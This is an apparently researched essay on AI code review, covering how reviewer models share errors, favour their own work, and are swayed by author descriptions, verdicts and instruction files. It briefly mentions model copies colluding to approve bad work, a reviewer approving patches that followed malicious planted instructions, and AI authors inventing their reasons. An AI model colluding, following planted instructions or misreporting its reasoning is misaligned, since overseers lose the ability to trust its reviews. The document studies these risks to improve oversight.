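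Across all the strong judges Hossain and colleagues tested, φ averaged 0.42 between judges from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models, so using a judge from another developer gave no added benefit here. Adjusting for how hard each case was for weaker judges hardly changed the correlation on the main dataset.

Chen gave 63 hard programming problems to 18 models, and all 18 failed on the same five. If a reviewer has to be able to solve a problem to see the error in a solution, none of those models would help with those five. Chen also gave a range of models the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right with the options, but every model failed on ten of the questions without them. The multiple-choice tests used in much of this research may therefore understate how often all models fail together, because models can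 guess.

### Whether a reviewer is easier on work like its own

A reviewer often works out its own answer and compares it with the author's. Kim and colleagues simulated this by grading every model against one model's answers instead of the answer key. The grading model marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

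The same thing happens when a model judges freely written answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark 39 models' answers right or wrong, again without an answer key. Models with a higher CAPA relative to the judge got better marks, even after allowing for their real accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model. Yet when the two models it judged took the questions as multiple choice, the Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

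In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's uncertainty about questions it could not answer accounted for, on average, 89.6% of its apparent preference for its own answers. Several earlier studies had reported such a preference. To check whether authorship was the cause, Roytburg and colleagues took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from a third model, and had the judge choose again. The judge often chose the third model's bad answer as well.

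Same-model review is still risky because a second session of the author's model has to find errors in the work that the model got wrong, which is also the work it judges least accurately. It would miss many of those errors even if it had no preference for its own writing. A different model can handle some of the tasks on which the author fails.

Some real preference also remains. On open-ended chat requests, the corrected figure was about zero for the smallest Qwen 2.5 models but 12 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. A related model can have the same bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of older open models, in which no judge rated its own answers. Judges still gave candidates from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than other judges gave the same candidates. Part of the reason seems to be that judges could more easily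 predict text from their own family. Controlling for this shrank the effect by 61%.

Recent results on self-preference conflict. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that on medical questions every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and favored answers from its own family by about as much. Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the author's name would not remove it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the apparent self-preference of ten judges disappears under controls. In the raw scores, GPT-5.5 gave its own work 0.86 points more than other models' work, while Grok 4.3 gave its own 0.67 points less. Self-preference is therefore a weaker reason to change models than shared gaps in knowledge.

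In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues measured how much a reviewer improves accuracy, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. Their measure assumes that the author model keeps trying until the reviewer accepts an answer. The benefit is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all the author model's answers that are right. If the author model is right 70% of the time and 80% of the accepted answers are right, the reviewer has added 10 percentage points.

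This benefit was largest when author and reviewer came from different model families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model reviewed itself. Reviewers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more like their own. The strongest models gained almost nothing from reviewing themselves, perhaps because they had already checked their work while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3, a reasoning model, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

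Reviewers also helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions of fact. A reviewer can often check a step of algebra that it couldn't have come up with, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as stating it. If a model doesn't know whether the yen has cents, a second session of the same model has little basis for checking the first one's answer.

### A stronger or weaker reviewer

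The reviewer's strength can matter more than its origin. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as author and reviewer on 116 programming contest problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the author model's draft, could not run anything, and had to return either the draft or a new version as the final program. Claude was the stronger author on these problems.

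| Author | Reviewer | Problems solved | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 106 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 96 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 104 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

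GPT-5.5 gained a good deal from reviewing its own work. It failed to fix 36% of its own wrong drafts, while Claude failed to fix 21% of them. Some of Claude's fixes were easy, though. In one case, it only had to remove formatting marks that kept the test program from reading the code. On Claude's ten wrong drafts, GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three, but ten drafts are too few to conclude much.

The weaker reviewer lowered the success rate on Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8% by rewriting programs that already worked. The setup encouraged these rewrites because the reviewer had to return a complete program. A reviewer that only leaves comments cannot break a program directly, but an author can still break it by following a bad comment.

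A team with access to a clearly stronger model should probably try it as the author first. Claude working alone solved more problems than GPT-5.5 did with either reviewer, and it cost $0.23 per problem, compared with $0.44 for a GPT-5.5 draft and a Claude review. However, these problems were self-contained, and working in a repository would require different skills.

One possible advantage of a weaker model is that its errors are less like the author's. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, φ between the strong judges and a group of small open models was only 0.07. Suppose a strong judge errs in 8% of cases. If it is paired with a small model that errs in 34%, as these did on average, both will be wrong in about 3.6% of cases. If it is paired with a second strong judge, with the φ of 0.56 from before, both will be wrong in 4.8%.

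The small model leaves fewer joint errors, but it disagrees with the strong judge in about 35% of cases, compared with 6.5% for two strong judges. The extra disagreements might be worthwhile where running a test can settle each one in seconds, but a person who has to read every objection will soon stop reading them.

### What different reviewers find in the same work

Song's experiment, the source of the φ example in the first section, comes closest to the choice a team faces because several reviewers looked for the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 30 pieces in Korean, ten of each kind, and then planted the 150 errors, five in each piece. The errors included wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions.

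The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the pieces, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model. Each reviewed the pieces in fresh sessions, with and without the request that had produced them. Claude also reviewed its work in the conversation where it had written it, once and then a second time. The ten conditions, each run three times on all 30 pieces, made 900 sessions.

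A program compared the reviewers' findings with the planted errors. The main score, F1, combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of the reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, so both misses and false alarms lower it.

| Reviewer, in a fresh session | Errors found, without the request | Errors found, with the request | F1, without the request | F1, with the request |
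|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author) | 27.1% | 21.8% | 28.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 38.4% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 24.9% | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 20.0% | 27.0% | 24.0% |

Even the best reviewer missed about 60% of the errors in an average session. GPT-5.4's lead over Claude in F1 was not statistically significant, and the lightest outside model did no better than the author's own model.

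Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session without the request and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference well within chance. The two conditions also differed in whether Claude could see the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a fresh session. Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation lowered the score to 21.7%, the only result that differed significantly from the fresh session's.

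Three of the four reviewers scored higher when the request was withheld, and GPT-5.4 scored the same. Song suggests that a reviewer without a list of requirements to check has to judge the work on its own merits. But Claude's gain was not significant, and Song did not test the other gains for significance. Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 points to 0.9 if failed sessions count as reviews that found nothing. A reviewer that hasn't seen the request also cannot notice when the work differs from what the user asked for.

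The earlier φ of about 0.3 came from the first run without the request, in which Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together the two models found 85 errors (56.7%), compared with about 96 expected if their misses were unrelated. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 errors (42.7%), significantly fewer than the mixed pair.

GPT-5.4 seems to have helped mostly by finding more errors than a second Claude session did, and much less by finding different ones. Claude's other two runs found only 37 and 29 errors. If all the reviewers' misses were unrelated, the first Claude run would be expected to find 79 or 74 errors when combined with one of these weaker runs, and 96 when combined with GPT-5.4. The expected gap is therefore 17 or 22 errors, and the actual gap was 21. This result may be a weaker argument for using a second model than it looks.

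A comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews fits this explanation. On the 29 pieces where no session failed, Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 82 of 145 errors, while two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found somewhat different errors. Of the errors that at least one of two fresh Claude sessions found, both found 52% on average. This overlap was 46% between a fresh Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session, and 60% between a fresh Claude session and Claude in the original conversation, so removing the conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude found.

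Several weaknesses limit what one can conclude from the study:

- Song is its only author.
- The matching program looked for Korean keywords, but in the first run 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, which may have cost Claude some credit.
- Claude's reviews survive only as summaries that another Claude session wrote into files, so nobody can compare them with the original output. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files.
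- The headline pair was among the best of the possible combinations. Depending on the runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions between 30.0% and 42.7%.
- Only one model represented each level of ability, so the study cannot separate the effect of a different model from that of a better one.

Song also recalculated the comparison on public data from older models, where a mixed pair found about as many errors as a same-model pair.

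The planted errors also make conditional miss rates harder to estimate, because Claude inserted them on purpose rather than making them unknowingly. A gap in Claude's knowledge would affect both the author and a same-model reviewer, but Claude knew the planted errors were errors, so such a gap need not hide them from the reviewer. The experiment may therefore make same-model review look more effective than it would be in real work.

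### Same model or another

The best argument for keeping the same model as reviewer is that it may understand the author's code better. In Song's experiment, Claude had the highest F1 on programs (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4), but GPT-5.4 was far ahead on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). Song attributes Claude's lead on programs to its familiarity with the patterns in code it wrote.

The details support a narrower claim. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the errors planted in the programs, 40.0% against 36.7%, but it also reported more things that matched no planted error. Some of those may have been real defects that nobody had planted, while others came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In Song's keyword search, 9.4% of the outside models' false alarms were of this second kind, and most of these were complaints that a feature or tool in Claude's work did not exist. An outside reviewer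 that is older than the author model is likely to raise more of them. A project's conventions are different because any reviewer can read them in the repository.

The argument for using a different model as the reviewer is that it can add knowledge the author model lacks. Chen's figures of 0.80 and 0.42 suggest that this added knowledge is useful, and Lu and colleagues found the same advantage in review itself. Copies of one model might also deliberately approve each other's bad work. Goel and colleagues mention that similar agents could find it easier to scheme together.

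On this evidence, the best default reviewer is a different model that is at least as good as the author model at the kind of work under review. Whether it comes from another developer matters less. If the author model is already the strongest available, a weaker outside model can still be useful, as long as it comments instead of rewriting and a test or a person settles its objections. The fallback is a second session of the author model. This helped GPT-5.5 a good deal and Claude Opus 4.7 not at all, so a team should test it on past mistakes by its own author model before relying on it.

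## Deciding how much of the author's account the reviewer sees

An agent that finishes a change leaves a lot of text behind. The one that wrote the shop's refunds has a conversation that may have run for hours, a closing summary, and a pull request description such as "converts dollars to cents, all tests pass". Whoever sets up the review decides how much of this the reviewer reads. The main options, from most to least shared, are:

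- The same conversation. A follow-up question asks the author whether its change is right.
- A summary with conclusions. A new session reads the author's report, including its own verdict on the work.
- A description of the change. The reviewer reads what the author changed and why, often next to the author's name and the results of earlier checks.
- The bare work. The reviewer has the request, the changed code and the repository, but nothing the author wrote about the change.

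How much of the author's account the reviewer sees matters because the account can lead the reviewer to repeat the author's mistakes. Suppose someone has corrected the shared workspace's page on units, but the author assumed dollars without opening it. A reviewer that has just read "converts dollars to cents" in the author's account may see no reason to open the page either.

### Asking in the same conversation

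Asking a follow-up question in the same session takes the least computation of any kind of review, because the software can reuse most of its earlier processing of the conversation. A new session has to process the code again.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same action in several versions of a conversation. In one version, the action appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation. In the others, it appeared as the model's own work, either in an earlier turn or in the same response as the rating. They define self-attribution bias as a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct, or less risky, when the conversation implies that the model produced it.

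One of their experiments used bug reports from real software projects. GPT-5 wrote patches and rated how correct they were, and a patch counted as working if it passed the project's own tests. The result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5, and rating every working patch above every failing one scores 1.

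GPT-5's AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its own previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Out of 100 pairs of a working and a failing patch, it would put about one in the wrong order in a fresh conversation, and 8 to 11 in the conversation where it wrote the patch. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left the order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged.

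Those figures describe one model on one task. The bias appeared in all ten models, but not in every task, and it was sometimes much larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that followed a malicious instruction planted in the code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 in its own.

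Stating who wrote the work had little effect. When the patch was in the user's message, a model's average risk rating typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Khullar and colleagues also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could think before rating and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias.

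A team could easily miss this problem, because teams usually test a reviewer on fixed examples that someone else produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. A team that relied on such a test would expect 0.99 but get something closer to 0.9 once the model reviewed its own work.

The remedy is to move the work into a new conversation for review. This may not always make a visible difference. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, found no significant gain over a single review in the original conversation, possibly because the planted errors were closer to fixed examples. Khullar and colleagues also used short tasks, so the size of the bias in a session of several hours is unknown. But starting a new conversation takes little effort, and I see no good reason to base the decision to release a change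 on a review done in the author's own conversation.

The new session can still read the old conversation as a document, which avoids self-attribution bias but also shows the reviewer everything the author concluded along the way.

### Passing on the author's conclusions

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, isolated the effect of a single conclusion. In a simulated supply chain, six agents handled the same goods in turn, from certifying the raw material to receiving the product at a shop, and each filed a report. Arslan planted one fault at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. An auditor, a different model from the agents, read the reports and had to name the step where the fault entered.

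An agent that noticed a problem reported the type of problem, described it in a few words, and filled in a field with the step it suspected. Arslan ran the audit with and without that field and left the rest of the reports unchanged.

| Model running the six agents | Had any agent named the true step? | Auditor correct, with the field | Auditor correct, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% |
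| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% |

A run counts as "yes" if at least one agent named the true step, even if others named wrong ones. In GPT-4.1 Mini's "no" runs, the auditor did much worse than a random guess among the five possible steps, which would be right 20% of the time. It was mostly repeating the agents. In 94% of these runs it chose a step that one of them had suggested, compared with 3% without the field.

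The auditor did better when it read the original documentation of the same runs instead of the reports, finding the true step in 60.3% of them. Deleting the field recovered most of that difference.

Deleting the field also removes correct suggestions, so the net effect depends on how often the agents are right:

change in accuracy = P(wrong) × gain when wrong − P(correct) × loss when correct

P(wrong) is the share of runs in which no agent named the true step, and P(correct) is the rest. For GPT-4.1 Mini, deleting the field brings a gain of 41.2 percentage points in the first group and a loss of 14.7 in the second. Deleting it therefore helps overall when P(wrong) is above 14.7 / (14.7 + 41.2), or about 26%.

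The agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini all missed the true step in 59.5% of these runs, so the formula gives a net gain of almost 19 points. With Claude Haiku 4.5 they missed it in 27%, just above that model's break-even rate of 25%, and the gain is less than one point. (Arslan also gives an overall rise from 26.0% to 35.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The two groups in the table would average about 31% and 49%, so the overall figure must include other runs, presumably ones in which no agent suggested a step.)

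The break-even rate varies with the models and the task, so a team can't simply copy it. Arslan repeated the test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, and deleting the field still helped wherever the agents were wrong, by 8.5 to 39 points. But with agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini, the two auditors lost 30.0 and 17.5 points where an agent had been right, which puts the break-even rate above 30% for both. In a second simulation, about a chain of software vendors, the gain was 48 to 61 points, with no clear loss. The software records apparently contained enough evidence to find the fault without the agents' help.

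The formula also treats every mistake as equally bad. That is reasonable when the question is which of five steps went wrong, but a code reviewer can either miss an error or raise a false alarm, and approving a bad refund is usually worse than questioning a good one. If the shop considered a missed error ten times as bad as a false alarm, and its reviewer had the same gain and loss as Arslan's auditor, the break-even rate would drop to 14.7 / (14.7 + 412), or about 3%. An author that gets 10% of its changes wrong would be well above that.

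A further test shows how much the auditor depended on the agents. Arslan gave it runs with no fault and told it that there might not be one. When all the agents had stayed silent, the auditor didn't report a fault in any of the 7,996 runs. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 Mini runs and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku 4.5 runs.

All of this comes from simulations, and Arslan designed the comparison after seeing earlier results, although the repetitions followed plans fixed in advance. It also concerns finding the source of a fault, which is a narrower job than reviewing a change. Still, the general point seems sound to me. A verdict from the author is useful mainly when the reviewer could not have reached it alone, and in those cases the reviewer is also least able to notice if it is wrong.

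### Reputation, framing and earlier verdicts

A pull request can influence its reviewer even if it states no conclusion about the code. It usually includes the author's name and the results of automatic checks, and both can affect the reviewer's judgment. So can the way the reviewer's instructions describe the task.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested these influences on eight models by changing the introduction while keeping the code identical. Each introduction had a reassuring and an alarming version. The main test set contained 435 C and C++ functions with a security flaw and 435 harmless counterparts. The table gives the percentage-point difference between the share of flaws a model found with the alarming version and the share it found with the reassuring one.

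| Reassuring / alarming version | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Five open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author is a principal security engineer / a new junior developer | −0.7 | −4.4 | +3.8 | +12.6 to +23.5 |
| Author is a long-time contributor / a first-time contributor | −0.4 | +1.1 | 0.0 | +11.2 to +45.9 |
| False alarms cause delays / missed flaws cause breaches | +13.6 | +21.5 | +19.9 | +19.8 to +36.3 |
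| Verify that the code follows guidelines / find violations | +16.9 | +11.5 | +5.6 | +15.0 to +30.4 |
| An earlier analysis found it safe / vulnerable | +28.1 | −9.3 | +4.3 | −9.4 to +40.9 |
| It passed / did not pass earlier security checks | +10.1 | −0.5 | +7.8 | +9.7 to +21.6 |

Differences of about one point or less are within chance. The author's reputation strongly affected the open models but hardly affected the three commercial ones. Framing (how the prompt describes the task or its stakes) shifted every model's results in the expected direction. The effect of an earlier verdict, called anchoring, varied most between models. Claude found far fewer flaws after reading that the code was safe, while GPT-5.2 found fewer after reading that it was vulnerable. As a share of what a model found with a neutral introduction, the average gap across all models and three programming languages was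 33.2% for framing, 23.5% for earlier verdicts and 18.4% for reputation.

Framing is the easiest of these to control because the team writes the reviewer's instructions. Compared with a neutral prompt, a sentence about avoiding delays lowered the share of flaws the reviewer found by an average of 25 percentage points. The warning about breaches made almost no difference. Asking the reviewer to look for guideline violations raised the share by 16 points.

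False alarms rose too. Across all combinations of model and introduction, each extra percentage point of flaws found came with 0.99 extra points of harmless functions marked as vulnerable. Suppose an alarming introduction raises the share of flawed functions a model flags from 60% to 80%, and the share of harmless ones from 58% to 78%. The model then finds a third more flaws but is no better at telling the two kinds of function apart.

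GPT-5.2's explanations also indicate that the security engineer's name made it more willing to object without showing it what was wrong. It passed nine flawed functions both with the neutral introduction and under the junior developer's name, but flagged them under the security engineer's name. Its explanation of the flaw was right for two, partly right for two, and wrong for five.

I would not conclude from this that context never affects a reviewer's ability. Half of the functions in the test were flawed, and only 49% to 55% of the functions the models flagged were flawed. The models could barely do the task whichever introduction they were given, so context could hardly have made them worse. A reviewer that is good at the task might react differently.

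### Claims the reviewer could check

Specific claims about the code work differently from a general increase in suspicion. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models functions from the same collection with notes from a code analysis program, and replaced some notes with false ones. These were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could test either claim by reading the function.

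The false notes affected more than a model's willingness to object. If that were all they changed, both kinds would have shifted its verdicts by similar amounts. One DeepSeek model found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. False alarms raised the same model's accuracy on the repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a repetition with seven newer models, false assurances lowered the detection of flaws by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of them.

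This matters for pull requests because an author's description consists mostly of assurances, such as "validates the input" and "handles empty orders", and hardly ever includes a warning that the change is unsafe. Reviewers will do the least checking where it matters most if they treat an author's claims the way these models treated a tool's.

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only two points, which could easily be chance. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate*, found a similar imbalance for explanations. One model answered 400 questions from a set of passages and explained its answers, and a verifier was given the passages, the answer and the explanation. A correct explanation changed the accuracy of the final answers by no more than one point compared with no explanation. A corrupted explanation changed the verifier's judgement of whether the passages supported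 the answer, and did so in 10% to 22% of cases. This rose to between 34% and 55% when the prompt also asked the verifier to check the explanation.

Some of those changes were reasonable, since the explanation was wrong. But the answer was often still right, and a single verdict can't express both. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on 100 of the questions, the verifier judged the answer supported in 84% to 90% of the corrupted cases and accepted the explanation in only about 12%. A code reviewer should likewise judge the change and its description separately, or it may reject good code because of a careless description. Such errors are common enough to matter, since 11 of 100 untampered explanations contained them.

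Liu and Gao also tried to make models more careful. Instructions in the prompt did not work reliably, and the most promising one failed on new functions. It worked better to check every claim in a separate call and then show the reviewer which ones the check had found false. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, without lowering it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

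In the shop, a separate call might check only whether the database stores refunds in dollars, which would work if the call could read the orders table. Liu and Gao's models had all the evidence, but a reviewer of a large repository often lacks some of it.

When an author revises its work and sends it back, seeing the earlier score can also bias the reviewer. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave 20 texts of decent quality a random low score and presented it as the result of an earlier round. Seven of eight models then rated the texts lower. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing but only 0.05 for code reviews, so this is mainly a concern for documents. A warning to disregard the score did not reduce the drop in the one case where they tested it.

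### The objection about false alarms

A reviewer that sees only the work may object to things the author did on purpose. Suppose the author is asked to refund "the order total", and a member of the shop's staff later says to leave out shipping. A reviewer that has only the original request will report the missing shipping as a bug.

There is some evidence for this worry. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), three researchers examined 100 false alarms from an AI reviewer and found that many arose because it poorly understood the developer's intent, the surrounding code or the project's conventions. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes ordinary review as reconstructing a colleague's intent, which a reviewer can normally do by asking. But it warns that an AI author may invent the reasons it gives.

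In the example, though, the reviewer is missing an instruction from the staff, not the author's opinion. A team can give the reviewer the request and everything people said during the work, while leaving out what the agent wrote. Similarly, when Anthropic has an agent's actions reviewed, it removes the agent's own words from what the reviewer reads.

Meta has built a system along these lines for code that its agents write. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe how it works:

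1. One model works out what the developer wanted from the conversation, the description and linked documents, without seeing the code.
2. Another model summarises what the code changes do, without seeing the description, the test plan or the conversation.
3. A third call compares the two and scores how far the change departs from what the developer wanted.

This gives the reviewer the purpose of the change without the author's account of how well it achieved it. The system assigned 64.4% of 118 changes to the same category as human raters, out of five categories, and most of its errors were off by one category. But the first step also reads the agent's replies and the description, so an author that misunderstood the request could pass that misunderstanding on to the reviewer. Maddila and colleagues did not test how much withholding the description from the second step improves the result.

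More context doesn't reliably reduce false alarms either. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI reviews of 350 pull requests with the comments of human reviewers. All eight models did worse with fuller context than with a short prompt that contained the changes and a summary. In Song's experiment, the fresh session reported fewer findings that matched no planted error (3.1 per piece) than the review in the original conversation did (4.2). The objection is a good reason to show the reviewer the instructions people gave, but a weak reason to show it everything the author wrote.

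### What to withhold, and when

The most practical arrangement is to review in two passes. In the first, the reviewer reads the request, any later instructions from people, the changed code and the repository, and records its findings. In the second, it reads the author's description, checks the claims one at a time, and lets the author respond to the findings. The author can cite evidence, such as a line in the refund policy, but an unsupported claim should not be enough to close a finding. This takes at least one extra call per change, and more if the description contains many claims.

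Some of the author's account will remain in the first pass because it is part of the code. The reviewer will find the description's claim repeated in a function name like `dollars_to_cents` and in a comment above the function. Removing comments is possible, but they may be the only record of why the code does something odd.

| Part of the account | When to withhold it | Cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
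| The author's conversation | Always as a place to hold the review. As a document, until the second pass | A new session has to process the code again |
| The author's verdict or suspected cause | In the first pass, if the author is wrong more often than the break-even rate | Correct leads disappear, which cost Arslan's auditors anywhere from almost nothing to 30 points |
| The author's name and seniority | Always | The reviewer can't give extra attention to inexperienced authors |
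| Explanations and assurances | Until the second pass | More questions about deliberate choices, and extra calls to check the claims |
| Scores from earlier rounds | Whenever the reviewer gives a new score, especially for documents | None, if the reviewer still gets the list of specific defects to recheck |
| The request and later instructions from people | Never in a review of whether the work does what they asked | – |

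A team that can run only one pass should base the choice on how much harm a missed error would do. For refunds, I would leave out the description and accept the extra questions. For a change to the wording of a help page, where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, including the description probably saves time overall.

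## Deciding which files and instructions both models read

A reviewer can assess a change without the author's description of it, but rarely without access to the workspace. The changed lines of the refund code don't show how the shop stores money. The orders table does, but the reviewer can just as easily find the outdated page on units. Denying the reviewer access to the workspace would prevent that page from misleading it, but would also remove most of the evidence that the page is wrong.

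### Why reviewers get the whole repository

The best-documented case for giving a reviewer access to the whole repository comes from OpenAI's code reviewer. Most earlier attempts gave a model only the change and perhaps a few surrounding lines, which is fast. Trębacz and colleagues compared this with letting GPT-5 search the repository and run code, and had engineers judge its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5 found many serious problems from the change alone, but also raised many false alarms. It found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code. Training a model specifically for review improved the results again.

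*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), from the network company Cloudflare, describes a similar experience. In their first attempt, engineers put a change into a prompt and asked a model to find bugs. The model reported syntax errors that did not exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it.

Some errors can't be seen from the change alone. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming a notification from `rawResponseItem/completed` to `rawResponseItem/done`. The new code compiles and looks like ordinary tidying, but another OpenAI product listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A rule in the repository's AGENTS.md records this dependency, and a reviewer that can't read the file would probably approve the change.

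OpenAI's evidence is weaker on whether the reviewer can check its own model's work. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known bugs from OpenAI's code. It found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than of those in human code, and limiting its reasoning time reduced its performance more on Codex's code.

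None of these figures is a conditional miss rate. The first two count only comments the reviewer made, so they leave out errors it missed. Trębacz and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer comments on people's pull requests, so it is hard to tell whether 36% is high or low. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is wrong more often about Codex's code, or that people put less effort into code they didn't write. Whether people act on a comment is also an imperfect sign of whether it was right. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments on her own code and realising only after an hour's work that the reviewer had been correct.

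The test on known bugs comes closest to measuring a miss rate. But an earlier version of the reviewer found those bugs before people confirmed them, so the test can't include a mistake that every version of the model overlooks. The true miss rate on Codex's errors could therefore be much higher than the rate in the test.

So the reviewer should usually have access, but a team still has to decide how far it should trust each kind of file.

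### The specification

A wrong specification misleads both the author and the reviewer, and often nobody notices until a customer or the person who asked for the work complains. A team can find past cases by looking for bugs whose fix also required correcting the specification. A review against the uncorrected specification could not have caught them.

Anthropic recommends checking a pull request against two files from earlier steps, a specification and an implementation plan. This is a good way to catch code that departs from what the team agreed. The plan needs more caution than the specification, though, because the author model may have written it. If the plan says to "convert the stored dollars to cents" but the stored amounts aren't in dollars, the reviewer will find that the code follows the plan even though the unit is wrong.

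Song withheld the requirements in some sessions. A team can instead add a source that the author neither wrote nor edited, such as the shop's refund policy. The reviewer can also list ambiguous parts of the request, such as "the order total", before it opens the code and sees how the author interpreted them.

### The instruction file

An outdated instruction can affect the work twice, once when the author follows it and again when the reviewer enforces it. Srikanth's results suggest that reviewers enforce written rules very reliably. OpenAI tested its reviewer on changes that broke known repository rules, mixed with harmless changes. With the rules in AGENTS.md, the reviewer made 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% without them. OpenAI did not test outdated rules, but a reviewer this responsive to instructions would presumably enforce many outdated ones too.

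A bad rule is fairly easy to notice when it makes the reviewer object to good code, and in Codex the comment can cite the rule behind it. A rule that wrongly prevents comments is harder to notice because there is no comment to examine. For example, Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its pull request reviewer, suggests telling the reviewer to skip whatever automatic checks already enforce. If someone later removes one of those checks, the reviewer will still skip that kind of error.

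The instruction file can also set how sure the reviewer must be before it comments. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for when a comment is worth making, which amounts to:

P(correct) × cost the comment would save > cost of checking it + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment costs $20 and a false alarm costs another $30. If missing a refund bug would cost $1,000, the reviewer should comment when it estimates the chance of a bug at more than about 5%. For a help-page mistake that would cost $50, the threshold is about 63%. A repository-wide rule to report only near-certain bugs would therefore block a comment about a 30% chance that the refund used the wrong unit. A team should set the threshold separately for each part of the code.

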